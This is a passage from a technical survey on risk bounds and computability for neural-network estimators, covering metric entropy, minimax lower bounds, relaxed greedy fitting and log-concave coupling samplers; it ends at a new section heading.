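In a dictionary of dimension d, K₀ balls can have a radius of order K₀^(−1/d). Choosing K₀ as a fixed fraction of K gives an approximation error of order K^(−1−2/d). Balancing this against a description cost of order K/n, leaving out logarithms, gives a risk of order

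n^(−1/2 − 1/(2d+2)).

For d = 10, the exponent is 0.545 instead of 0.5. Klusowski and Barron's version for truncated least squares replaces 2d + 2 with 2(d + 3), which gives an exponent of 0.538.

Huang reports the corresponding result for ℓ1-penalised squared error in *Penalized Squared Error and Likelihood*. For dictionaries with suitable covering properties, the risk bound for the ℓ1-penalised estimator is smaller than both √(log p/n) and the bound for greedy selection with a penalty on the number of terms. This is consistent with the comparison of the two indices, which assumed that the statistician could find the best network of each size. A greedy search may need more units than that network to reach the same error, and each extra unit increases the penalty.

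## How much of the d log n cost is unavoidable

The bound √(d log n / n) has a factor d, a factor log n and the power 1/2. All three come from describing a network by listing its units one by one and placing each on a d-dimensional grid, and some other descriptions are shorter.

A short calculation links the length of a description to the risk. Suppose an ε-cover of a whole class of networks has log-cardinality Aε^(−β). Fitting over the cover gives a risk bound of order

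ε² + Aε^(−β)/n,

which at the best ε is of order (A/n)^(2/(2+β)). Networks of variation V need about V²/ε² units, so listing them on a grid gives β = 2 and A = V²d log n, and hence the familiar bound. A better description has a smaller A or a smaller β.

The size of the smallest cover also limits how well any estimator can perform. Yang and Barron proved in 1999 that, under suitable conditions, the minimax risk (the smallest worst-case risk any estimator can achieve) is of the order of the ε² at which the metric entropy equals nε² (recalled in Klusowski and Barron, 2017, *Minimax Lower Bounds for Ridge Combinations Including Neural Nets*). Mao and Xu interpret metric entropy as the length of the best finite encoding of the functions, so this part of the description length is unavoidable.

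### Describing a unit by sampling its weights

If the internal weights of a unit have a bounded total, only a few of them can be large, so a short list of coordinates can replace the full grid. Klusowski and Barron (2016) prove this by applying the sampling argument behind the 1/m approximation rate to the weights of a single unit.

Let |a|₁ ≤ v₀, treating the shift as the weight on a constant input. Draw coordinate j with probability |a_j|/v₀, and let the draw be the vector with v₀ times the sign of a_j in position j and zeros elsewhere. With any remaining probability, the draw is the zero vector. The mean of a draw is a. For an input x in the cube, the product of a draw with x is at most v₀ in absolute value, so the average ā of M independent draws satisfies

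E(ā·x − a·x)² ≤ v₀²/M.

The same bound holds for the average over any set of sample points, so some ā meets it. If the activation function has slope at most 1, the unit's outputs then change by at most v₀/√M in root mean square. Precision ε therefore takes M = (v₀/ε)² draws. Each draw has 2d + 1 possible values, so there are at most (2d + 1)^M possible averages, and the log-cardinality is at most

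(v₀/ε)² log(2d + 1).

The list of averages is the same for all samples, so codelengths based on it do not depend on the data, even though the average that best represents a particular unit depends on the inputs.

The table compares the length in nats of one unit's description under this cover and under the grid for v₀ = 1. Draws that differ only in order count as one.

| Inputs d | Grid, ε = 0.1 | Sampling, ε = 0.1 | Grid, ε = 0.01 | Sampling, ε = 0.01 |
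|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 52 | 63 | 142 |
| 100 | 409 | 188 | 631 | 981 |
| 1,000 | 4,091 | 399 | 6,308 | 5,402 |
| 100,000 | 409,000 | 857 | 631,000 | 40,200 |

Sampling is better than the grid when there are many inputs and the precision is coarse. Each additional decimal place of precision multiplies the number of draws by 100 but adds only 2.3 nats per weight on the grid.

### Risk bounds that depend on log d

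This dependence on precision slows the rate. Write r = log(d + 1)/n, and set V, v₀ and all constants to 1. In the proof for the penalty on total weight, a representative network has K sampled units, each replaced by its neighbour in the cover. The penalty per example must then be of order

Kr/ε² + 1/K + ε.

The terms are the description length, the error from sampling K units, and the error from rounding them. With the best K, the first two terms are about √r/ε, and the best ε is then r^(1/4). This gives a risk bound of order (log d / n)^(1/4).

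The rounding error is linear in ε because the noise multiplies the difference between a unit and its neighbour. Klusowski and Barron reduce this error in several ways. Without noise, only the squared difference matters. With noise, they can restrict the fit to a finite list, because the proof then involves only the squared distance between the target and its best representative in the list. They can also assume that the slope of the activation function is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate. The linear effects of randomly rounding the weights then cancel on average, leaving an error of order ε².

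| Search | Activation function | Noise | Rounding error | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | Bounded, Lipschitz | Yes | ε | r^(1/4) |
| Continuum | Bounded, Lipschitz | No | ε² | r^(1/3) |
| Continuum | Slope also Lipschitz | Yes | ε² | r^(1/3) |
| Finite list | Bounded, Lipschitz | Yes | ε² | r^(1/3) |
| Finite list | Slope also Lipschitz | Yes | ε⁴ | r^(2/5) |

ReLU units with bounded weights have bounded slope, but the slope jumps at the kink. Squared ReLU units meet the stronger condition. (In section 5.1, Klusowski and Barron print "card", the number of functions in the cover, in several places where they mean its logarithm. They also state there that the power 2/5 holds for any bounded Lipschitz activation function, but their lemma gives it only when the slope is Lipschitz too.)

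If we ignore logarithms, r^(1/4) is smaller than √(d/n) when d exceeds √n, and r^(1/3) is smaller when d exceeds n^(1/3). For a million examples, these thresholds are 1,000 and 100 inputs. If we keep the logarithms and compare against √(d log(n/d)/n) instead, they fall to about 290 and 19.

For a million greyscale images with 10,000 pixels each, the simplified d log n bound was about 0.75, while the three powers of r give 0.055, 0.021 and 0.010. Including the constants again makes the bounds much larger. If the responses lie between −1/2 and 1/2 and the variation is 1, Klusowski and Barron's penalty for the first case gives a risk bound of 2.9. This bound needs about 15 billion images to fall below 0.25, the guarantee for a constant function.

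### How later work reached the power 1/2

These covers describe the weights of each unit separately. A network with 1/ε² units, each described by 1/ε² draws, takes 1/ε⁴ draws in total, so β = 4 and the power is 1/3. Barron and Klusowski's later papers on deep networks avoid this multiplication.

ReLU units are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The important quantity then becomes the path variation V, found by multiplying the absolute weights along each path from an input to the output and summing these products over all paths. For one hidden layer, V is the sum of |c_k| |a_k|₁, with shifts counted as weights. In 2018, *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* used sampling to build a sparse cover of whole networks. Its risk bound for L layers of weights is of order √(L³ log d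 / n).

Barron and Klusowski (2019), in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*, improve this to V√((L + log d)/n). They first show that any ReLU network can be rescaled so that the weights entering each unit sum to 1, with the inputs multiplied by V. Then, instead of constructing a cover, they bound the Gaussian complexity of the class,

C = E max_f Σ_{i=1}^{n} ξ_i f(X_i),

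where the ξ_i are independent standard normal variables. C measures how closely the class can fit pure noise.

The proof replaces the sum by exp(λ Σ ξ_i f(X_i)) for some λ > 0 and removes the layers one at a time. A weighted average of units cannot fit the noise better than the best unit, so forming averages adds nothing. Applying the activation function adds nothing either, because its slope is at most 1 and its value at zero is zero. Choosing a sign for each unit costs a factor of at most 2 per layer. Once the layers are gone, only the 2d functions Vx_j and −Vx_j remain. Each has an exponential moment of at most exp(λ²V²n/2), so

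C ≤ (L log 2 + log(2d))/λ + λV²n/2.

The best λ gives C ≤ V√(2n(L log 2 + log(2d))). The factor 2^L, which multiplied the whole bound in earlier arguments, now appears inside a logarithm, as the term L log 2.

A bound on C directly gives a bound for least squares. Suppose the target is in the class and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The fit has no larger training error than the target, so its average squared distance from f* at the training inputs is at most

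(2/n) Σ W_i (f̂(X_i) − f*(X_i)),

where W_i is the noise. The part containing f* has mean zero, and the rest has mean at most 2σC/n. For the million images, with L = 2, V = 1 and σ = 1/2, the bound is 0.0048. This is an explicit guarantee at the observed inputs, and Barron and Klusowski obtain the same order for new inputs.

The result still has a description-length interpretation. Sudakov's inequality, which bounds the size of covers by Gaussian complexity, implies a metric entropy of order V²(L + log d)/ε². So β is 2, as for the grid, but log d replaces d log n. Barron and Klusowski use an entropy bound of this kind to show that a suitable multiple of V is a valid penalty.

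According to *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024), least squares with one hidden layer attains √(log d / n) when the number of units is of order √(n/log d). *Total Path Variation for Deep Nets with General Activation Functions* (2019) extends the path-variation complexity bounds to every Lipschitz activation function that is zero at the origin.

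Removing the factor d from the rate does not always reduce the bound, because V can also depend on d. For the Gaussian target exp(−|x|²/2), the constant C_f is about 0.8d, so the step-unit bound grows like d^(3/2). The available bound on the target's ReLU variation, twice the second Fourier moment, grows like d², so the log d bound is worse by roughly √d. The log d bound is better for targets such as g(a·x) with bounded |a|₁, where the variation need not grow with d.

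### Why a penalty without log n fails

Akaike's criterion adds a constant penalty for each parameter, so its penalty per example is of order (number of parameters)/n. A one-dimensional example shows how it fails for step units. Let the target be zero, the inputs uniform on [0, 1] and the noise Gaussian with variance 1, with no limit on the outer weights. Two step units can form a bump of height Y_i around a single observation, which reduces the training error by Y_i²/n. The two units have four parameters, for which Akaike's penalty is 8/n, so adding the bump lowers the criterion whenever |Y_i| > 2.83.

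About 47 in 10,000 observations meet this condition. Adding all these bumps lowers the penalised criterion by 0.0086 on average. The estimator lowers it by at least as much, and its average squared value at the observed inputs is at least as large as the reduction. If each jump lies midway between neighbouring inputs, the risk on new inputs is almost equal to that average squared value. The risk therefore stays above about 0.0086 however large n is, whereas a bound of the desired form would be at most a constant times 4/n.

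A larger constant penalty per parameter only raises the threshold. But if the penalty per parameter is proportional to log n, a bump adds 4 log n / n. With 10,000 examples, the bump must then contain an observation larger than 6.1 in absolute value to offset its penalty, which happens in about one sample in 80,000.

Cheang and Barron attribute the difference to homogeneous metric dimension, a property that Barron, Birgé and Massart defined in 1999. Roughly, a class of functions has this property if the number of small balls needed to cover a larger ball depends only on the ratio of their radii. Linear models with p coefficients have it, since at most 5^p balls of radius r/2 cover a ball of radius r, for any r. Distinguishing the functions near the target therefore takes a number of nats proportional to p, even at high precision. Step networks lack the property because they can form n separate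 bumps of height 1 and width 1/n, all at distance 1/√n from the zero function and √(2/n) from each other. Identifying one of these bumps takes log n nats.

### Exact 1/n bounds for parametric models

Even for smooth parametric models, resolvability bounds are of order (log n)/n, although the optimal risk is of order 1/n. The codelengths must satisfy the Kraft inequality on a grid whose spacing shrinks like 1/√n, so the description of each parameter gets longer as n grows. Brinda and Klusowski remove the log n factor by changing the proof instead of the estimator.

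They add to Li's proof a function that they call a pseudo-penalty. It may depend on the unknown target but not on the data, and the estimator never uses it. One choice is half of n d(f*, f), where d(f*, f) is the Bhattacharyya divergence. Its expected value at f̂ is half of n times the risk, so it can move to the left-hand side of the inequality. For maximum likelihood without any penalty, this gives

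E d(f*, f̂) ≤ 2 [ min_f D(f*, f) + (2/n) log Σ_f A(f)^(n/2) ],

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and A(f) the affinity of f with the target. The Kraft sum has become a sum of powers of affinities. A distant function contributes almost nothing, because it has almost no chance of fitting the data better than the target.

To estimate the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 from n examples, we can use a grid that covers the whole real line with spacing √(2/n). The affinity at distance Δ is exp(−Δ²/8), so the sum is about Σ_k exp(−k²/8), or 5.0, for every n. The nearest grid point adds a divergence of at most 0.25/n. The bound on squared error is therefore 28/n, while the sample mean has risk 1/n. The earlier method, applied to the interval from −2 to 2 with a grid spacing of 2/√n, gives a bound of 43/n for 10,000 examples and 80/n for 100 million.

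With p parameters, the same argument works if the affinity falls at least as fast as exp(−c|θ − θ*|²) around some parameter vector θ*. On a grid with spacing of order 1/√n, the logarithm of the sum is then of order p. Brinda and Klusowski verify this condition for exponential families whose sufficient statistics have a covariance matrix with eigenvalues bounded away from zero. They also allow slower decay far from θ*, which covers many location families.

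Neural networks can violate the condition. If a hidden unit has outer weight zero, its internal weights have no effect on the function. So when the target does not need that unit, about n^(d/2) grid points have affinity 1 with the target, and the logarithm of the sum is at least about (d/2) log n. The log n factor therefore returns when the model has more units than the target, and a penalty on the number of units has to handle this case.

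### Gains over the power 1/2 in low dimensions

Stratified sampling groups similar units into balls of radius ε₁, and a suitable choice of ε₁ raises the exponent to 1/2 + 1/(2(d + 3)). Let u = d log(n/d + 1)/n. Ignoring constants, the main part of the penalty per example is ε₁√u, and the number of balls, about ε₁^(−d), contributes a term of order u ε₁^(−d−2). The two terms are equal when ε₁ = u^(1/(2(d+3))), which makes both of order u^(1/2 + 1/(2(d+3))).

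The gain applies only to very large samples. Klusowski and Barron set ε₁ to 3v₀ times this expression, and their proof requires ε₁ ≤ v₀, so that a ball is smaller than the whole dictionary. Even with the noise constant set to 1, meeting this condition takes about 1.6 million examples for two inputs and 800 trillion for ten.

Direct use of a cover of the whole class gives a slightly better exponent. By a known bound on the entropy of convex hulls, the log-cardinality is at most of order dε^(−2d/(d+2)). Substituting β = 2d/(d + 2) in the general calculation gives a risk of order

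(d/n)^((d+2)/(2d+2)).

The exponent equals 1/2 + 1/(2d + 2), the same as in the simplified calculation for stratified sampling.

### Lower bounds for every estimator

The 2017 paper uses networks of sine units, √2 sin(πa·x), with |a|₁ ≤ v₀ and total outer weight at most v₁. The inputs are uniform on the cube and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. If the coordinates of a are non-negative whole numbers, different units are orthogonal. There are M such units, excluding the zero function. The proof uses many combinations of L of these units, each unit with outer weight v₁/L, such that the combinations are far apart. It then shows that n examples contain too little information to tell the combinations apart.

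For ten inputs and v₀ = 5, there are 3,002 waves. Each candidate target combines 50 of them, with v₁ = 1. A combinatorial lemma gives at least e^125 such combinations, any two of which differ in at least ten places, so their squared distance is at least 0.004. Each combination has squared norm 0.02, so 5,000 examples carry at most 5,000 × 0.02/2 = 50 nats of information about which one is the target. By Fano's inequality, any method of identifying the target fails with probability at least 0.59. An estimate closer to the target than half the minimum distance would identify it, so no estimator has worst-case risk below about 0.0006.

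In general, the information is about nv₁²/L nats, while the logarithm of the number of combinations is at least of order L log M. Equating them gives a squared distance, v₁²/L, of order v₁√(log M / n). Counting the waves then gives two lower bounds, up to constants:

- v₁√(v₀ log(1 + d/v₀)/n) when d exceeds v₀;
- v₁√(d log(1 + v₀/d)/n) when v₀ exceeds d.

Both require the number of distinct waves, M, to be at least of order n, up to logarithmic factors. Klusowski and Barron show that v₀ much larger than log n is enough for the first, and d much larger than log n is enough for the second. With v₀ = 1 there are only d waves, so d must be nearly as large as n.

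The factor d is therefore unavoidable for sine networks with internal weights as large as d. It is avoidable when v₀ stays bounded, and for v₀ = 1 the lower bound v₁√(log(1 + d)/n) has the same order as the path-variation upper bound. In 2017 the best upper bounds of this kind had exponents below 1/2. Klusowski and Barron asked then whether the lower bounds could be raised to meet them, but the later work lowered the upper bounds instead.

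The results extend to step units, but in a weaker form. A sine wave whose internal weights total v₀ has variation about 4.4v₀ with respect to steps of height −1 and 1. If we fix the step variation at V, v₁ can be at most V/(4.4v₀). For v₀ ≥ d, the second lower bound is therefore at most of order V/√(dn). Because this falls as d grows, the bound does not establish that the factor d is unavoidable for step networks of fixed variation.

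The conditions also allow faster rates when d and v₀ are fixed. *The Rate of Convergence of Variation-Constrained Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Ding, 2021) proves a mean squared error of order n^(−1+2δ) for any δ > 0, regardless of width, which is nearly the parametric rate. A smooth dictionary with bounded internal weights can achieve such a rate because it has few clearly different functions in a fixed dimension. ReLU networks of bounded variation cannot, because their kinks make the class too large.

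### Sharp entropy in a fixed dimension

Jonathan Siegel and Jinchao Xu proved matching upper and lower bounds on the metric entropy at scale ε when the variation is bounded and the inputs are uniform on a bounded region. The entropy is of order ε^(−2d/(d+1)) for step units and ε^(−2d/(d+3)) for ReLU units.

The class with a bounded first Fourier moment lies between them. A packing like the one Ma and Yang use gives a lower bound on its entropy. There are about R^d orthogonal cosine waves with frequency of order R. Giving each a coefficient of size R^(−d−1) keeps the first moment bounded, whatever the signs. For some constant c, we can choose about 2^(cR^d) sign patterns such that any two differ in a fixed fraction of places. The distance between any two of the corresponding functions is then of order R^(−1−d/2). Setting this distance equal to ε gives a lower bound on the entropy of order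 ε^(−2d/(d+2)).

| Class | Exponent of 1/n in the minimax risk | d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step units, bounded variation | (d + 1)/(2d + 1) | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| Bounded first Fourier moment | (d + 2)/(2d + 2) | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.505 |
| ReLU units, bounded variation | (d + 3)/(2d + 3) | 0.714 | 0.565 | 0.507 |

The power 1/2 is thus not optimal in any fixed dimension, but it is close when d is large. With 100 inputs and a million examples, raising the power from 0.5 to 0.507 makes n^(−1/2) only 10 per cent smaller. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that the entropy lower bounds for shallow ReLU classes also hold for the corresponding deep classes, so greater depth does not make the problem easier in the worst case.

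When the entropy has no logarithmic factor, the minimax risk has none either. The log n in √(d log n / n) then comes from describing units separately rather than from the class itself. Some entropy results for shallow networks had logarithmic gaps between their upper and lower bounds. Lu and Huang (2025), in *Approximation Rates of Shallow Neural Networks*, report removing such factors, as Ma, Siegel and Xu had conjectured was possible. Their proofs need careful checking, because an example in the introduction relies on the false claim that exp(−n^(2/3)/4) is larger than n^(−1/6) for large n.

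The following table collects the bounds, omitting constants. In the first four rows, the constants may depend on the dimension.

| Class and regime | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Regular model with p parameters | 1/n | 1/n |
| Step units, fixed d | (log n / n)^((d+1)/(2d+1)) | n^(−(d+1)/(2d+1)) |
| Bounded first Fourier moment, fixed d | n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), up to logarithms | n^(−(d+2)/(2d+2)), up to logarithms |
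| ReLU units, fixed d | n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) | n^(−(d+3)/(2d+3)) |
| Sine units, v₀ ≥ d, d much larger than log n, v₀ at most polynomial in n | v₁√(d log n / n) | v₁√(d log(1 + v₀/d)/n) |
| Sine units, d > v₀, v₀ much larger than log n | v₀v₁√(log d / n) | v₁√(v₀ log(1 + d/v₀)/n) |
| Sine units, v₀ = 1, d of order n or larger | v₁√(log d / n) | v₁√(log(1 + d)/n) |

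## Whether the penalised estimator can be computed

The risk bounds apply to a network that minimises the penalised criterion. If the fitted network's criterion value is within A of the minimum, the bound rises by at most a constant times A, so an algorithm has to make A small in a reasonable time. The difficult part is choosing the internal weights. Once they are fixed, the outer weights are easy to find, because squared error is a convex function of them.

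### Why the search is hard

Suppose we move the internal weights a of one unit in a direction u. The second derivative of half the squared error on one example is

(cφ′(a·x) u·x)² − (Y − f(x)) cφ″(a·x)(u·x)²,

where c is the outer weight. The first term is never negative. The second takes its sign from the residual and the curvature of the activation function, so the criterion can curve downwards as well as upwards. It also has many equivalent minima. Reordering the units leaves the function unchanged, so a best network of five different units appears at 120 places in the space of weights, and points between them are usually worse. Klusowski and Barron call the problem "highly non-convex" and consider it unclear why gradient descent succeeds in practice.

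Some versions of the problem are intractable unless P = NP. McDonald and Barron cite V. H. Vu's result that, under this condition, no polynomial-time algorithm for networks of m step units and d inputs can guarantee an average squared training error below a constant times (md)^(−3/2). The result does not rule out reaching an error of order 1/m on noise-free data, which is all the risk bounds require. For 85 units and ten inputs, 1/m is 0.012 and (md)^(−3/2) is 0.00004.

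### Relaxed greedy fitting

A greedy algorithm adds one unit at a time and keeps the internal weights of the earlier units. The relaxed version also shrinks the old fit before each addition. It starts with f₀ = 0, and step k has three parts:

1. Compute the residuals Y_i − f_{k−1}(X_i).
2. Find a unit h_k, of either sign, whose average product with the residuals is as large as possible.
3. Set f_k = (1 − α)f_{k−1} + βh_k, with α and β chosen to minimise the criterion.

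Take first a noise-free target f of variation V, with α = 1/k and with h_k and β chosen jointly to minimise the error. Barron, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximation and Learning by Greedy Algorithms*, give a short proof that this attains the 1/m rate. Let r_k = f − f_k. For any unit h and weight β, the new error would be

(1 − 1/k) r_{k−1} + (f/k − βh).

Set β = V/k and draw h at random as in the existence proof for m-unit approximations, so that Vh has mean f. The bracket then has mean zero and average squared norm at most M/k², where M = V² − ‖f‖². The algorithm's choice is at least as good as the average draw, and therefore

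‖r_k‖² ≤ (1 − 1/k)²‖r_{k−1}‖² + M/k².

If the squared error after k − 1 steps is at most M/(k − 1), the right-hand side is at most M(k − 1)/k² + M/k² = M/k. By induction, the squared error after m steps is at most M/m, which is the same bound as for random sampling. The random draw appears only in the proof, so the algorithm does not need to know the sampling distribution.

Shrinking the old fit matters. The pure greedy algorithm omits this step, and Barron and colleagues cite a dictionary and a target of finite variation for which its squared error falls no faster than m^(−0.54).

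### Noisy data and imperfect searches

With noisy data, the algorithm fits the responses Y instead of the target. Here ‖·‖² is the average square over the training examples and ⟨·,·⟩ is the average product. Let f be any comparison function of variation V, and suppose the search finds only a unit whose product with the residuals is at least 1/c times the largest possible.

Klusowski and Barron show that this is enough. Let r_k = Y − f_k, and consider the choice β = αcV. The new residual is (1 − α)r_{k−1} + α(Y − cVh_k), with squared norm

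(1 − α)²‖r_{k−1}‖² + 2α(1 − α)⟨r_{k−1}, Y − cVh_k⟩ + α²‖Y − cVh_k‖².

Since f is V times an average of units, and the largest product is at least the average one, ⟨r_{k−1}, cVh_k⟩ is at least ⟨r_{k−1}, f⟩. The middle inner product is therefore at most ⟨r_{k−1}, Y − f⟩, which is at most half of ‖r_{k−1}‖² + ‖Y − f‖². Now let e_k = ‖r_k‖² − ‖Y − f‖², the excess of the training error over that of f. Collecting terms gives

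e_k ≤ (1 − α)e_{k−1} + α²b, with b = c²V² + 2(c + 1)V‖Y‖ − ‖f‖².

With α = 2/(k + 1), the recursion gives e_k ≤ 4b/(k + 1) whenever e_{k−1} ≤ 4b/k, so after m steps the excess is below 4b/m. The algorithm optimises α and β, so it does at least as well. With α = 1/k, the same recursion would give only b(1 + log m)/m. Klusowski and Barron's proof has "no less than" at one point where it should have "no more than".

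The coefficient of ‖Y − f‖² in this bound is exactly 1. That term includes the noise variance, so a coefficient of 1.1 would leave an excess of a tenth of the noise variance, no matter how many units the algorithm added.

An imperfect search makes b larger. If V = 1, the responses have root mean square 1/2 and we drop the term −‖f‖², then b is 3 for an exact search, 7 for c = 2 and 111 for c = 10. Guaranteeing an excess of 0.01 then takes 1,200, 2,800 and 44,400 steps respectively.

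### Optimisation error in the risk bound

Klusowski and Barron include a penalty on total outer weight in the greedy criterion. Step k replaces the old total weight v by (1 − α)v + αcV, so for a convex penalty the same recursion applies, with f charged as if its variation were cV. The truncated estimate then satisfies

E‖Tf̂_m − f*‖² ≤ (τ + 1) min_f { ‖f − f*‖² + E pen(cf)/n + 4E b_f/m },

where b_f is the constant b for the comparison function f. The last term is the optimisation error. Klusowski and Barron choose m between √n and n to make it negligible. For a million examples, τ = 2.25 and b = 3, it contributes 0.039 after 1,000 steps and 0.0039 after 10,000. These are far more steps than the 85 units that were best under the simplified unit-counting bound, but this penalty does not charge for the number of units, so extra steps cost only computing time.

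Barron and colleagues analyse the greedy estimator with a penalty on the number of units. They use a finite dictionary of n^a functions, run the algorithm, and choose the number of steps k that minimises the training error plus κk log n / n. For every k and every combination h of dictionary elements, the risk is at most

2‖f* − h‖² + 8V_h²/k + Ck log n / n,

where V_h is the variation of h. If the dictionary approximates a target of finite variation well enough, the best k gives a risk of order √(log n / n). The choice of h is free, so the target need not have finite variation, and if the full dictionary can approximate every square-integrable function, the risk tends to zero for every target.

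Greedy fitting has weaker guarantees than exact minimisation. Barron and colleagues note that its 1/m rate cannot be improved in general, even for a target that is the sum of two dictionary elements. The nearly 1/n risk bound for a target with five units relies on finding the best five-unit network, so the greedy analysis does not provide that bound.

The proof also requires a very large constant, κ ≥ 2568B⁴(a + 5) for responses between −B and B. With B = 1/2, a = 1 and a million examples, the penalty is 0.013 per unit, so the penalty for 19 units exceeds the error of predicting zero. Barron and colleagues call this value of κ pessimistic and suggest choosing k on held-out data instead.

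### Each step is still a search in d dimensions

The greedy algorithm replaces one search over dm internal weights with m searches over d weights each. With a finite dictionary of a million functions, for example, an exhaustive search would have to compare more than 10^381 subsets of size 85, while 85 greedy steps require only 85 million average products.

A dictionary of neural units can be too large to search exhaustively. Each point in the grid for one unit with ten inputs and precision 0.01 takes only 63 nats to describe, but an exhaustive search has to visit up to 10^27 points. Step units have the same problem in high dimensions. With 10,000 examples in general position, they produce about 100 million different patterns in two dimensions, which a computer can check, but about 5 × 10^33 in ten. Barron and colleagues can bound the risk for step units without truncating the dictionary,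 but they say that a practical scheme still has to restrict the directions to a finite set.

Following the slope of the correlation can fail because each search is itself non-convex. Suppose the residual is the wave cos(πk·x), with inputs uniform on the cube and whole-number frequencies k, and the units are cosines cos(πa·x). Let a agree with k except in one coordinate, where they differ by u, and suppose that k has a nonzero entry among the others. Relative to its maximum, the correlation is

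sin(πu)/(πu).

It equals 1 at u = 0 and 0 at all other whole numbers. Between these zeros, its absolute value has lower peaks, including 0.22 near u = 1.43 and 0.13 near u = 2.46. A hill-climbing search along this coordinate therefore stops at one of the lower peaks if it starts more than 1 away from the correct frequency.

The first of these peaks would still satisfy the greedy theorem with c = 4.6. With two wrong coordinates, the peak is 0.047 and c is 21. Each further wrong coordinate multiplies c by 4.6, so the tolerance for imperfect searches does not remove the exponential dependence on dimension.

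Klusowski and Barron list several methods with proven guarantees, but most assume that the target is exactly a network. One of these also requires knowing the input distribution, and another takes time exponential in d unless the outer weights are positive and sum to 1.

### Sampling instead of optimising

McDonald and Barron avoid optimisation by averaging over networks. In their notation there are K units and N examples. They fix each outer weight at V/K or −V/K and give the internal weights w_k of each unit a uniform prior on the region |w_k|₁ ≤ 1. The posterior density is then proportional to

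exp(−(β/2) Σ_i (y_i − f_w(x_i))²),

where β controls how much the data count, and the estimate is the posterior mean of f_w(x).

Computing this mean requires samples from the posterior. Markov chain methods can sample in polynomial time from a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm is concave. The posterior is not log-concave, because the Hessian of its logarithm contains the same residual-times-curvature term that makes squared error non-convex.

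McDonald and Barron therefore introduce an auxiliary variable ξ_ik for each example i and unit k, equal to w_k·x_i plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/ρ. Conditioning on these variables adds

−(ρ/2) Σ_{i,k} (ξ_ik − w_k·x_i)²

to the log density of the weights. The added term is concave. If the residuals are at most R and the second derivative of the activation function is at most a₂, then ρ ≥ a₂βRV/K is enough to cancel the upward curvature. The density of the weights given ξ is then log-concave.

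The sampler must first draw ξ, so the density of ξ also has to be log-concave. This holds if, given ξ, the inputs w_k·x_i to the units have variance at most 1/ρ in every direction. A high input dimension helps, since each internal weight has prior variance at most 1/d². After restricting ξ to a set of probability at least 1 − δ, with δ ≤ 0.05, McDonald and Barron prove that both densities are log-concave when

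Kd ≥ C(βN)² and K log(2Kd/δ) ≤ βN.

The sampler draws ξ and then w given ξ, which yields a draw from the original posterior. The activation function must have two bounded derivatives, so the theorem covers tanh and squared ReLU units but not step or ordinary ReLU units.

The first condition requires a very large network. If V, the activation function and its first two derivatives are all bounded by 1, and the responses lie between −1/2 and 1/2, then C is at least 300. With N = 10,000, β = 1 and 350 units, d must be at least 86 million. Repeating the inputs raises d without changing the functions the network can represent, but ten inputs would each have to be copied more than eight million times. McDonald and Barron conjecture that Kd ≥ CβN is enough, for some constant C.

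The same idea can replace the search within a greedy step. McDonald and Barron (2024), in *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors*, sample the new unit from a density that favours a high correlation with the residuals. With a Gaussian prior of small enough variance, both densities are log-concave in any dimension. With a uniform prior, and the data weighted as lightly as their risk analysis allows, the proof of log-concavity requires d to exceed a multiple of n.

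### Why sampling and risk control have not met

The risk bounds for this method use a discrete prior, uniform on the points of the region |w_k|₁ ≤ 1 whose coordinates are multiples of 1/M. There are at most (2d + 1)^M such points, so describing K units takes at most MK log(2d + 1) nats. The risk bound contains this codelength divided by βN, so it is useful only if MK is of smaller order than N. In *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, McDonald (2025) proves a risk bound of order (log d / N)^(1/4) with M and K of order (N/log d)^(1/4), which is about 18 for a million examples and 10,000 inputs. For the greedy version, the exponent in the risk bound improves to 1/3.

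The sampling theorem uses the continuous prior. McDonald and Barron say that it extends to the discrete prior if M is of larger order than N, but that condition is incompatible with the risk bound. An ordinary weight grid does not give the continuous prior a useful bound either, because it takes on the order of Kd log N nats and the sampling condition makes Kd at least C(βN)². They state that they were "not able to combine statistical risk control and polynomial-time sampling simultaneously".

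McDonald tries to connect the two priors by randomly rounding each continuous weight vector to a grid point, with the continuous vector as its mean. A conjectured inequality would then give the continuous prior a risk of order N^(−1/6), up to logarithms. But the rounding error, once multiplied by βN, is too large for the standard inequality, and the best bound he can prove for it does not shrink with N. He leaves the connection open. The version that McDonald and Barron published in *Mathematical Statistics and Learning* in 2026 still guarantees only the sampling.

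### Networks trained by gradient descent

People usually train networks by gradient descent on all the weights at once. The resolvability bound applies to a network trained this way only if its penalised criterion is close to the minimum. McDonald and Barron know of no algorithm that guarantees this in polynomial time for networks with fewer units than examples and outer weights of order 1/K.

One step in the proof for bounded responses applies to any candidate that training produces. The candidate's risk is at most C times the expected sum of two terms: its training error minus the target's, and its penalty divided by the number of examples.

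Suppose gradient descent, followed by rounding to the grid and clipping, produces a network with five units and ten inputs from 100,000 examples. If its training error exceeds the target's by 0.01 on average, the risk bound is 0.041, with C = 1.75 and a penalty of three times the 441-nat codelength. The bound holds even if a much better network exists. But evaluating it requires an estimate of the noise variance, and the bound does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low training error.

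Existing convergence proofs mostly concern very wide networks. Many apply only in the neural tangent kernel regime, where the network loses the advantage of adapting its units to the target. Others show that training converges to a global minimum of the training error when the network has more units than there are examples, but McDonald and Barron point out that without controlling the weights, for example by bounding their total, it is unclear whether the fit predicts well.

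For restricted targets, a risk bound can cover the training procedure. *Shallow Neural Networks Learn Low-Degree Spherical Polynomials with Feature Learning* (2025) proves such a bound for a two-layer network after a given number of gradient steps, when the target is a low-degree polynomial on the sphere. Results for broader classes tend to assume exact minimisation, as Ma and Yang do for their minimax rates. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) also covers only the minimiser of the training error, which it describes as potentially very hard to compute. In its simulations with a five-dimensional model of extreme values, the trained networks nevertheless came close to the Bayes estimator on 500 test samples.

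## Description length when a network has more parameters than data

### Where counting parameters fails

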